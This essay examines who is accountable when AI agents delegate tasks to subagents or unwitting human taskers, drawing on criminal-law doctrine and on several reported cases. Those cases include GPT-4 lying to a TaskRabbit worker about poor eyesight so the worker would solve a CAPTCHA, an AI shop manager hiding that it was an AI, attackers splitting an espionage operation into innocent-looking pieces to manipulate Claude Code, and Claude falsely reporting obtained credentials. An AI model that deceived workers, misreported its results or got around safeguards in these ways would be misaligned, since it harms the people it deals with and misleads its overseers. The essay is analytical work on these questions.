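# Accountability when AI agents delegate to subagents or unwitting humans

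## How a task passes from a person to AI agents and on to other people

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running searches, sending messages, editing files and paying for things. It can also delegate parts of a job to other AI agents or to people paid to do a single task. When delegated work causes harm, it may be hard to say who should be held accountable. Part of this difficulty is old, since employers, contractors and criminals have always acted through other people. Having software in the middle makes it worse, because no court can imprison a program, and the person who carries out the last step may not know what the step is for or that a program hired them.

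### From one AI agent to several

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the term "AI agent" only for systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. For example, an AI agent can run a phishing campaign, while a chatbot can explain how to run one. An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The developer (the company that builds the AI agent) adds a way of breaking large tasks into smaller ones, a store of past information, and tools, which are connections to outside software such as a search engine or a payment service. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request, ordinary software executes it, and the result comes back as more text. The model then writes its next request, and this repeats until the job is finished or something stops it.

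Large jobs often go to several AI agents at once. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for software teams from the company that makes the Claude models, recommends that most uses start with an arrangement in which an orchestrating agent receives the task, decides how to split it, does some of the work itself and sends the rest to subagents. Each subagent works in its own context window, meaning the text its model has to go on, and returns a condensed result. The orchestrating agent then combines the results. The design condenses results to keep the orchestrating agent's own context short, but Anthropic warns that critical details often get lost or summarised away after several handoffs. This loss is more serious for accountability than the engineering nuisance the guide treats it as, because the missing detail may be that a document was confidential or that the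 user had ruled a method out.

The subagent may belong to a different company. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in 2025, lets AI agents from different makers find each other and exchange work. A company publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what its AI agent can do and how to reach it. Other AI agents read the card and send tasks, which *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) says happens "without a human brokering the handoff". The Agentic AI Foundation, which published that piece and hosts the standard, counts more than 150 organisations behind it and reports live use in finance, supply chains and phone operating systems. The calling agent sends messages and receives status updates and finished results. The A2A Project's documentation, *Key Concepts in A2A*, describes the receiving agent as "opaque" to the calling agent, which doesn't need to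 know the other's inner workings, memory or tools. Companies have good commercial reasons to want this, but the agent handing out the work may have no view of how the work gets done.

An AI agent may delegate to a person when a step needs a human body. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation from an AI agent to a human as a distinct case, alongside the more familiar human-to-AI and AI-to-AI kinds. Online marketplaces now offer an interface for it. On RentAHuman, which is aimed at AI agents that hire people, an agent can call functions that search for workers by skill and price, message them, post a task and accept an applicant. The sample posting in its instructions offers $35 for about an hour's work collecting a package from a post office. An AI agent can open an account there without any human operator, but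 a person may still be involved in payment, since a hire on a standard account produces a checkout link that somebody has to pay.

A person who takes on a single job like this is a tasker. A delegation chain is the full sequence of people, AI agents and tools from the first instruction to the final act. The principal is the person or company on whose behalf the work is done, and an AI agent's deployer is whoever puts it to work. One chain can contain several deployers.

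### The folder: an invented example

In an invented case, a shop owner asks an AI agent to find out what a rival will charge next season. The agent passes the job to a subagent that another company runs. The subagent hires a courier through a marketplace to collect a folder that, according to the posting, was left behind at the rival's office. The courier believes the posting, picks up the folder and delivers it. The folder holds the rival's price list, which the shop owner had no right to take.

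What the owner wanted can vary while every later step stays the same:

- The owner ordered the theft, and used the AI agents to get it done at a distance.
- The owner wanted only lawful research, such as reading catalogues and trade news, and would have refused the folder.
- The owner wanted the prices and did not care how anyone got them.

A burglar who works alone gives the instruction, knows the purpose and does the act. In the folder case, the owner gave the instruction but the courier did the act. If the owner ordered a theft, then the owner knew the purpose. If the owner wanted lawful research, possibly no human knew it, because a program produced the false phrase "left behind" and the only person who read it believed it.

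*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes a test in which one AI agent receives a task and may refuse it, forward it unchanged, or forward an altered version, for instance with sensitive context removed or the intent reworded. The next agent sees only the instruction it receives, not the original task or the first agent's reasoning. This restriction is a design choice in the test. Real systems may pass more along, but delegation does not ordinarily require them to. Tomašev and colleagues point out that someone with bad intentions can exploit this by splitting an illegal plan into pieces that each look harmless, so that the harm becomes visible only when the results are combined.

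### What an overseer can see

Oversight of a chain may fall to the owner, a deployer's compliance staff, a marketplace moderator or, much later, a court. What each can learn depends a great deal on their position relative to the chain. In the folder case, they would see roughly the following.

| Position in the chain | In view | Out of view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop owner | The instruction and the final list of prices | The courier and the folder, unless the report mentions them |
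| Logs of the owner's AI agent | The instruction, the request to the other company, status updates, the result | How the subagent obtained the result |
| Company running the subagent | The incoming request, the subagent's plan, the marketplace posting | The owner's original wording |
| Marketplace | The account, the posting, the messages, the payment | Why anyone wants the folder, and whose it is |
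| Courier | The posting and the folder | Everything that came before the posting |

Contracts explain some of the gaps in what a delegator can see. Suppose A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. A usually has no contract with C, and so has no right to inspect C's work. B may also prefer not to tell A about C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should monitor C and send A a signed report, so A would check B's monitoring rather than C's work. That could work if B is competent and honest, but it gives A very little assurance if B isn't.

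Logs can omit the AI agent that started a task. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which one AI agent delegates to another, which then uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log records the call and the agent that made it, but not the agent that started the task, so an investigator can't trace the call back to its source.

A marketplace moderator could often tell from account labels that software posted a job, but the labels do not establish on whose behalf it did so. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports that the prefix of a RentAHuman account identifier depends on the kind of software connection behind the account. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, notes that platform metadata labels some of the accounts offering work as agents or bots.

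### Act, mental state and fault

Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty mental state, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states drew on, ranks four mental states from most to least blameworthy. A person acts purposely when they are trying to bring about the result, and knowingly when they are practically certain it will follow, whether or not they want it. A person acts recklessly when they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway, and negligently when they fail to notice such a risk but a reasonable person would have noticed it. Many other countries use a similar ranking, though they draw the lines somewhat differently.

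Each offence specifies the minimum mental state the defendant must have had. Negligence can be enough for a homicide charge. Theft under the Code requires a purpose to deprive someone of their property, and the courier, who thought the folder belonged to the client, had no such purpose. Criminal lawyers would call the courier an innocent agent, a person who carries out the act of a crime without the knowledge that would make them guilty.

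Wilful blindness falls between knowledge and recklessness. It means strongly suspecting something and deliberately not checking. Many courts treat this as knowledge, because otherwise people could escape conviction by arranging not to find out. The US Supreme Court set two conditions in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Indifference alone is not enough. Three shop owners might type the same instruction to an AI agent with different states of mind. An owner who never thought about the agent's methods is negligent at most. One who saw a real risk of theft and went ahead is reckless, and one who strongly suspected theft and told the agent to leave its methods out of the report comes close to wilful blindness.

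Mental state matters less in tort law, which covers civil claims for compensation. The usual basis for a claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone else. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even after taking every reasonable care. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, trace the division in American law between products, whose makers and sellers face strict liability for defects, and services, where courts ask whether the provider took reasonable care. The division is less clear for defective designs, because many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to asking about care. Software has features of both products and services. Gabison and Xian think that AI agents move towards the service side as they become more autonomous, which would make the care taken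 by the people around them the main issue. A principal can be directly at fault for choosing an unsuitable helper or failing to supervise one. An employer can also be liable without being at fault, under *respondeat superior*, for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of the job.

None of these rules applies to the AI agent itself, because software is not a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights, owe duties and be a party in court. Legislatures have given this status to companies but not to programs. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law on people who act for others, concludes that a program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent, which is a person who acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. It describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt observes that the *Restatement*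 qualifies this with the words "at present" and cites only one article in support, while several scholars have argued the opposite. Even so, Kolt describes the exclusion of AI agents as the apparent consensus.

The exclusion makes it harder to assign responsibility in chains of delegation. In the older legal sense, a subagent is a person whom a legal agent appoints to help with the principal's work, and the agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. In the folder case, a program appointed the subagent. The program cannot be held responsible, so responsibility must fall to the shop owner, the company that runs the subagent, a developer, or nobody.

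### Responsibility gaps and many hands

A responsibility gap is a situation in which harm occurs and nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. Andreas Matthias named it in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines that learn. People normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that the maker and the operator both lose that control when a machine changes its own behaviour through learning, so it is unfair to blame either of them, and that nobody can sensibly blame the machine.

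The folder case comes closest to an accountability gap when the owner wanted only lawful research, because nobody intended a theft or predicted this one. Whether there is a gap depends on how precisely a person must foresee the harm. No one could have predicted the details, a courier and a folder, but it is much easier to predict that an AI agent might try something improper when it has access to a hiring marketplace and is asked for prices the rival has not published. In negligence, it is often enough to foresee the general kind of harm, so the gap is probably wider for criminal guilt than for compensation.

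The problem of many hands is different, though it can look the same to the rival who lost the folder. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political scientist Dennis Thompson described how so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it becomes hard to say who is responsible for any of them. In the folder case, several parties were each partly at fault. The owner wrote a vague instruction, the other company let its subagent hire strangers without review, the marketplace did not question the posting, and the courier did not call the office to ask. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains, where it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect the user to audit an AI agent many links away. Sometimes one person was plainly guilty but no records exist to prove it, which calls for better records more than for a new theory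 of blame.

Lawyers and engineers have proposed four main ways of deciding who is accountable. The oldest comes from criminal law and treats a person who commits a crime through an unwitting helper as if they had committed it directly. Another holds whoever deploys an AI agent responsible for what it does, much as an employer is responsible for what an employee does. Some scholars think that rules made for one principal and one human helper fail over a long chain of delegation, and want new rules to divide liability among developers, deployers and users. Others argue that no rule can assign responsibility unless every handoff leaves a record and limits what the next AI agent may do.

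## Recorded cases of AI agents using people and other agents

People who argue for one of these four approaches often reason from invented cases like the folder because few real ones have been recorded. The real cases include a 2023 test in which GPT-4 hired a worker online, a marketplace where software can hire people, two small businesses with AI managers, and a spying campaign in which human hackers gave an AI agent its work in harmless-looking pieces. In most of these cases, a person had already decided that the AI agent should involve other people, but retellings tend to leave that person out.

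### The TaskRabbit test of GPT-4

The best-known case comes from a safety test of GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 did claim during the test to have poor eyesight, but the rest of the usual account is wrong or badly incomplete. In that account, GPT-4 ran into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out), had the idea of hiring a human to solve it, and got through by making the claim about its eyesight.

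At the time of the test, ARC Evals, now called METR, was checking whether a model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 included a short excerpt from the test. The excerpt drew more attention than the evaluators had expected, so they published the transcript, with account details removed, as *The TaskRabbit example*. TaskRabbit is an online marketplace for errands and household jobs.

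The researchers told GPT-4 in its prompt to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves CAPTCHAs for customers. They also told it that it wanted to use the service, that it could not process images, and that opening an account required solving a CAPTCHA. They supplied a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown.

GPT-4 could not operate a web browser, so it wrote commands and a researcher typed and clicked by hand, then described the resulting page to the model in text. The researcher was "fairly forgiving" when a command was unclear. GPT-4 itself wrote the job post, offered $20, and picked a tasker from the list. The post accurately described the work, including the need to solve a CAPTCHA to open the account. The tasker asked whose email address to use, received one, and reported about six minutes later that the account was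 ready. GPT-4's only lie so far was using the name the researchers gave it.

GPT-4 then tried to log in and met another CAPTCHA. Its next line of reasoning was "I can delegate this task to another instance of myself." A researcher replaced that step with a statement that the tasker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 continued from the inserted text and went back to the chat to ask for help. The model's own first idea, using another AI agent, was a poor one because a copy of GPT-4 would presumably have had the same trouble with images. The idea of going back to the tasker came from the researcher.

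The tasker solved the puzzle from a screenshot, but the site presented another, and GPT-4 sent a second screenshot in the chat. The tasker then asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the tasker that it had a vision impairment. The transcript shows no instruction to say this, though ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of the opening prompt, and the false name had already put the model in the role of a human. The tasker sent the answer. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip before returning to the login page, and by then the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher ended the test to avoid troubling the tasker further.

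ARC Evals deliberately helped the model, to see what might be just beyond current systems' abilities, and stopped giving that kind of help in its later published tests. The transcript is therefore good evidence that a 2023 model could tell a worker a useful lie without being asked to, but poor evidence that it would have looked for a worker on its own. The tasker knew what the job was, but not who wanted it done or why. If the account had later been used for fraud, the people who wrote the prompt would have been the obvious ones to question.

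### RentAHuman and a study of 303 job posts

GPT-4 needed a researcher to act for it on TaskRabbit because TaskRabbit was designed for human customers. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets software post jobs directly. The company reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and in December 2026 its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles. These are the company's own numbers, and profiles are easy to create.

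The best evidence on what people and programs post there is *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, for which two independent researchers downloaded all 303 publicly visible job posts on 20 February 2026. Of these, 99 came through programmatic channels, the connections the site provides for software, and 204 through the ordinary web page.

The 99 jobs may include some posted by a short script that a person wrote, and others posted by an AI agent that a person told exactly what to post. The count can also miss automated posts, because a program that operates a web browser looks like a person in this data. The researchers treat 99 as a lower bound on automated posting, which seems right, but AI agents may have posted fewer than 99 jobs.

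The posts showed other signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs under three different names, with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. Across all programmatic posts the median gap was 4 minutes, against about 34 minutes for posts made through the web page. Many posts reused the same template, and a few told workers to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a person reading the post beforehand would probably have caught. These signs suggest that software did the posting, but they are weak evidence that an AI agent made the decision, since an ordinary spam script would leave most of the same traces.

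Some of the posts are stranger. An account called "Clawdia" wanted someone to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." The researchers think the technical detail in the robot post suggests that a program wrote it. They may be right, but people probably wrote some of the odder posts for fun. 57% of the posts date from the site's launch week, when it was getting a lot of press, and the researchers set aside two offers of about a million dollars as satire.

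Workers could not have told from the site whether a person or an AI agent had posted a job. Each post had a field for the type of poster, which was set to "human" in 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. Posts also did not have to explain what the work was for. One automated service had workers telephone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a program. That task was very likely harmless, but a post for a harmful one would have looked much the same to a worker.

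The two researchers labelled the posts separately for signs of abuse, agreed on most of them and settled the rest by discussion. They sorted the abusive ones into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Posts | Median pay per worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 |
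| Identity impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | $60 |

The $25 that the paper's summary gives as the median price of this kind of work is the median for all posts on the site, including innocent ones. Most of the abusive posts paid less. The researchers also do not explain why their classes of abusive posts add up to 35 when they count 51 abusive posts in their test of screening rules.

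Even the higher count is about 17% of posts. The researchers cite earlier work that found abuse in around 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where people hire people. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that opening a marketplace to software produced an unusual amount of abuse. The paper's two most detailed examples of fraud, a request for bulk account creation and a request for a stand-in at job interviews, were both posted through the ordinary web page. The most likely explanation for both is the familiar one of a dishonest person looking for helpers.

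It is also unclear how much of the work people did. The 303 posts offered 12,049 places, since one post can ask for hundreds of workers, and posters had filled 295 of them, or roughly 2%. That count may miss some completed work. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, sent in proof, and never heard back or got paid. Of the 37 posts marked as completed, 35 recorded no filled places. The researchers suspect that posters routinely take the work at the application stage and then disappear. One trial is weak evidence for this, and a poster who lost interest would leave the same record.

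The researchers also wrote seven simple screening rules, based on keywords and on thresholds such as many places at low pay, and ran them over all 303 posts. The rules flagged 52 posts, of which 51 were abusive. This result somewhat overstates the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote them after reading and labelling the same posts, and reclassified two borderline posts as abusive after the rules had caught them. Posters could also reword their requests once they knew how the rules worked. Still, the site appeared to have no screening in this period, and a few hours' work would have caught the crudest posts. That would be relevant to a court deciding whether a marketplace took reasonable care.

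### AI managers in San Francisco and Stockholm

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, has disclosed much more about its instructions than can be learned from a job post. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a gift shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. According to SFist (2026), the company signed a three-year lease and told Luna to create, stock and staff a shop for less than $100,000 and to turn a profit. Later that month the company opened Andon Café in Stockholm, with an AI manager called Mona.

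Luna advertised on the jobs site Indeed and interviewed applicants by telephone. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, and turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience. Luna hired two full-time workers. According to Anochie (2026), it also used TaskRabbit and Yelp to find people for painting and furniture assembly. Three years after the GPT-4 test, an AI agent could hire through TaskRabbit without a researcher operating the mouse. Luna also mistakenly tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because a menu listed countries alphabetically.

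Luna did not always tell applicants that they were dealing with an AI unless they asked. It explained that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and probably put off good ones. Language models do not always explain their own behaviour reliably, but Luna's explanation was at least a statement of policy. Andon Labs could read it and either stop the practice or let it continue, so the company is partly responsible for the omission, whoever first thought of it. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, classes Luna's false statements and its monitoring of staff as harms to workers' rights.

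Mona, the AI manager of a café in Stockholm, posted jobs on Indeed and LinkedIn and held telephone interviews, an Andon Labs employee told Euronews (2026). One barista saw the post on 1 April and took it for a joke. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* reports that he accepted the job after a half-hour interview with the AI, so he presumably knew what he was agreeing to. Mona also obtained permits, chose suppliers and signed a three-year electricity contract. The baristas made the coffee and dealt with the results of Mona's ordering. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account that Mona bought 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

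In that exchange, people below the AI agent in the chain caught a mistake that it had missed. They could do so because they knew what the eggs were for and could see the kitchen. A tasker with a one-line job post has neither advantage. Staff at the San Francisco shop were sometimes unable to step in. In June, two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty could not accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised staff to do so. The sale took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

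The shop's workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. In its launch announcement, quoted by Fortune (2026), the company promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and added "For now." Fortune also reports that the Stockholm café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. So the AI managers choose and direct people, but in San Francisco the employer is an identifiable company.

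How much Luna decides alone is harder to establish. A post in *On Running a Real Business*, published in the AI agent's name, lists stock orders, art consignment deals and changes to staff schedules among the decisions that no human approved beforehand. It adds that problems such as a broken checkout tool go to "the Board". The post replied to a request for logs separating human decisions from AI ones, but it gave a description rather than a log.

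### The dismissal at Andon Market

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that its AI agent Luna had fired an employee, which the company believed was the first time an AI manager had done so. Most headlines also described the AI as doing the firing, including *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). Fuller accounts describe something closer to the company dismissing the employee after leading Luna to recommend it.

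Luna had written a staff handbook that said three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook, a common failure in AI agents that run for months, and the employee stayed in the job despite continuing to arrive late.

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) and most other reports say that the employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, gives the same total but adds that Luna, the AI manager, formally recorded only 6 of the 17 and let the other 11 pass. In a dispute over the dismissal, a tribunal that relied on Luna's own records would see about a third of the lateness. TechFeed also mentions other complaints, including private purchases on the company card, so lateness may not have been the only reason for the dismissal.

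The employee's dismissal depended heavily on people. Someone at Andon Labs told Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that the same person also told Luna about earlier warnings, and that Luna at first recommended only a formal warning but recommended dismissal after more prompting. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

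Asking whether someone is really the right fit suggests that they may not be, and asking again after a milder answer is a strong hint. Without those prompts, the employee would probably have stayed, at least for a while. Andon Labs acknowledged in its announcement that "we had to remind her to act", and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human manager would have fired the person much sooner. The company also replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays included the same prompts, they tested whether a model would agree to a dismissal that its principal seemed to favour, not whether it would initiate one.

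Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports the company's statement that human management steps in only if the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. In this case, however, people stepped in because the AI was making no decision at all. A rule that counts vetoing the AI's decisions as human involvement, but not prompting it to act, would leave out most of what the humans did.

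Public records can lose the same detail. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), another AI-generated entry, summarises the event as the AI firing an employee and puts financial losses in the headline as though the dismissal had led to them. The shop had never made a profit, and its founders had not expected one. Reports also differ on which model was involved. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Luna ran on at launch. By December the tablet on the shop counter read "Claude Fable 5.2", as shown in a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*. Andon Labs has kept the name "Luna" while changing the software underneath, so anyone tracing a particular decision to a particular model would need the company's logs.

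There is little doubt that Andon Labs should answer for the dismissal, because it employed the worker, deployed the AI agent, prompted it and approved the result. Responsibility would be harder to assign if those roles were split, for instance if a shop owner rented an AI manager from another company and simply followed its advice.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the cases so far, the AI agent had at least as much information as the people it used. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a case in which the agent had less information than the hackers using it. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks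 and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse such work. The attackers got round this by dividing the operation into small technical tasks that each looked routine, and by telling Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Security firms do carry out such tests with their clients' permission, and much of the work looks the same without it. To tell the difference, Claude would have needed facts from outside the task, and the attackers controlled those.

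Several instances of Claude worked at once, while the attackers' own software divided up the operation and passed results along. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each attack. These decisions mattered most for blame, and included whether to move from looking at a target to breaking into it, and what information to take. The percentage can mislead because it measures only labour, and someone who does a tenth of the labour can still make every choice that turns the work into a crime.

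The estimate also comes from Anthropic alone, which had the account records and an obvious interest in how the episode was presented. It might have wanted to play the episode down or to advertise its product's capability, and it's hard to say which motive was stronger. The report does include unflattering details. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. So the people at the top of this chain received some false reports and had to check the AI agent's results before relying on them.

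Calling Claude "unwitting" is a loose use of the word and does not imply that Claude believed anything. The text it was given described an authorised test, and no single task plainly contradicted that description. In this respect Claude was like the courier in the folder case, but it handled many pieces of the same job, and a system quicker to flag possible misuse might have connected them. Anthropic eventually connected them after noticing unusual activity in September 2025. It spent about ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

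Anthropic could do this because the pieces passed through its own service. If the attackers had spread the tasks over models from five companies, each company would have held a fifth of the evidence, perhaps too little to notice the attack. Tomašev and colleagues warn about this danger of splitting an illegal plan into innocent-looking parts. The 2025 campaign shows that this tactic works on AI agents, at least for a time, and the marketplace study gives little reason to think that human workers would do much better with the same amount of information.

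### Whether an AI agent has turned to people on its own

These cases contain no confirmed instance of an AI agent with an ordinary task deciding for itself to bring in a person, so they don't show how often that happens. GPT-4 was prompted to hire someone, and Andon Labs told Luna to staff a shop. An Andon Labs employee said of Mona that "she figured out that someone needed to make the coffee", but that is an obvious inference for a program in charge of a café. Luna and Mona had real discretion over whom to hire and what to tell them, but very little over whether to use people at all.

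The best candidate is an account on RentAHuman with the names "Cursor Agent" and "User", which posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. Cursor is a programming tool with a built-in AI assistant. The assistant may have been outsourcing parts of its work, possibly without the programmer noticing, or a programmer may have asked it to. The researchers could see only the posts and say they cannot rule out a human operator. They describe the evidence for AI agents acting outside their principals' wishes on the site as partial, and they found no posts that they could trace to an outsider hijacking someone else's AI agent.

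Calculating a rate would also require a count of the tasks in which an AI agent had access to a hiring marketplace and could have used it, including the many uneventful ones that nobody writes up. Nobody has published such a count. The known cases became public because a company was running a test, wanted publicity for an experiment or caught an attacker, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often AI agents use people or other agents.

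None of the cases shows an AI agent using a person to escape oversight. The recorded deception targeted workers and customers, and the people in charge could see it. A researcher was reading GPT-4's text when it wrote that it intended to make up an excuse. When asked, Luna explained why it had left the AI out of job listings. Claudius, an earlier shopkeeping AI agent that Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, once claimed in Anthropic's lunchroom to be a human in a blue blazer. The TaskRabbit test comes closest, because paying a person to solve a CAPTCHA defeats a control against programs. But the researchers had chosen that goal, and the control belonged to a website, not to the people supervising the model.

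This is weak reassurance, because nobody designed the TaskRabbit test or the Andon experiments to find out whether an AI agent would hide work from its supervisors by giving it to a person. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, and current models can carry out long tasks that it could not have attempted. If an AI agent had used a tasker in this way through RentAHuman in February 2026, it would have left a public post labelled "human" and probably nothing else that an outsider could find. To recognise such a case, an investigator would have to match the post to the agent's instructions and to the reasoning it produced before posting. The deployer would hold those records, if anyone kept them.

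## The view that the person behind an unwitting helper is the offender

Suppose the deployer did keep those records, and they show that it told its AI agent to arrange a theft. For more than four centuries, criminal law has held that someone who intentionally gets an unknowing person to do a criminal act has committed the crime themselves. The helper is called an innocent agent and is not guilty of any crime.

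Helpers are usually innocent because they don't know what they are helping with, but they can be innocent for other reasons. *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (Alldridge, 1990) begins with Fagin in *Oliver Twist*, who sends out boys to steal handkerchiefs. The boys may know they are stealing, but they are too young to be criminally responsible. A tasker hired by an AI agent is normally an adult of sound mind, so the main issue is what the tasker knew.

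In *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004), two judges of the High Court of Australia relied on a 1972 definition of acting through an innocent agent by the Law Commission of England and Wales. Under it, a person does this by intentionally causing someone who lacks the required fault or capacity to carry out all or part of an offence's external elements, meaning everything except the mental state. The words "or part" are useful when an AI agent has split up the work. If three unwitting couriers each carry off a third of a machine, the person who sent them for that purpose has taken the whole machine.

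### Why an unknowing act does not break the chain

Criminal law normally traces a harm back no further than the last person who knew the relevant facts and freely chose to bring it about. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone else, who injected himself and died. Kennedy had helped, but in law he had not caused the death, because the other man chose to inject himself and knew what was in the syringe.

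A nurse who gives a patient poison, believing it to be medicine, has not chosen to kill. The law holds the person who switched the bottles in order to kill responsible for the death. Old English authorities took the same view, as Justice Kirby recounted in *Pinkstone*. Someone who sent poison through another person was the murderer if the person delivering it did not know what it was. If that person knew, the sender was only an accessory, someone who helps or encourages another person's crime.

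To be guilty, the person behind the helper must have caused the helper's act and had the mental state that the offence requires. The helper's innocence doesn't make anyone else guilty. In most of the hard cases with AI agents, a person started the chain of delegation but lacked the required mental state.

Alldridge suspects that the doctrine owes more to court procedure than to ideas about causation. English courts held that nobody could be an accessory unless there was a perpetrator who could be convicted. For a long time prosecutors could not even charge the accessory until the perpetrator had been convicted, a rule Parliament finally abolished in 1826. If a poisoner had an unwitting nurse give the poison, the nurse could not be convicted of murder, so the judge had to treat the poisoner as the perpetrator or let the poisoner go.

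Alldridge would abolish the doctrine. Courts would instead ask whether someone did a wrongful act, regardless of any personal excuse, and if so, convict the person behind them as an accessory to that act. A shop owner who sent a courier to steal a folder would be guilty under either approach.

### Poison and air freight

The oldest standard case is *Saunders and Archer*, from the 1570s. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, although he had meant to poison his wife and she had given the child the apple.

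In *Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave laudanum, an opium preparation, to the nurse the baby lived with and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and put it away. Her young son later gave the baby a fatal dose, and the court convicted the mother of murder. The case resembles a chain of AI agents because the plan failed at the first handover and someone the mother had not chosen completed it. On that reasoning, a principal who orders a theft cannot escape liability by showing that the AI agent hired a courier the principal had never heard of.

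The doctrine also covers giving false information to an unwitting helper. In *Butt* (1884), Butt misinformed his employer's bookkeeper, who entered the information in the accounts in good faith. The court convicted Butt of falsifying the accounts.

In *White v Ridley* (1978), the accused sent a box of cannabis from Singapore to Australia by air freight, and the airline did not know what was in it. After arriving in Australia, he suspected that he was under surveillance and tried to stop the shipment, but failed. The High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for importing the drug. By Kirby's account, the majority's decision depended on whether he had done everything reasonably necessary to stop the shipment. An owner who ordered a theft, then changed their mind and typed a cancellation that never reached the subagent, would face much the same question.

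*Pinkstone* shows how far an airline's acts can count as the sender's. In October 1999 Anthony Pinkstone left a box at an airline's cargo counter in Sydney, addressed to someone in Perth. It held 725 grams of methylamphetamine. His lawyers accepted that the airline was an innocent agent and that its carriage of the box was therefore legally his own act. They disputed only the handover in Perth, where a police officer in an airline uniform gave the box to the man who collected it.

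Alldridge concludes that there is "precious little authority" for innocent agency in English law, while Justice Gibbs thought in *White v Ridley* that the doctrine was well settled at common law. They disagree less than these statements suggest, because Alldridge mainly objects to attempts to extend the doctrine to helpers who acted under threats or had some other excuse. Nearly all the English cases that Alldridge accepts as examples concern helpers who were ignorant or very young, and a deceived courier clearly belongs to the first group.

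### What the court decided in Cogan and Leak

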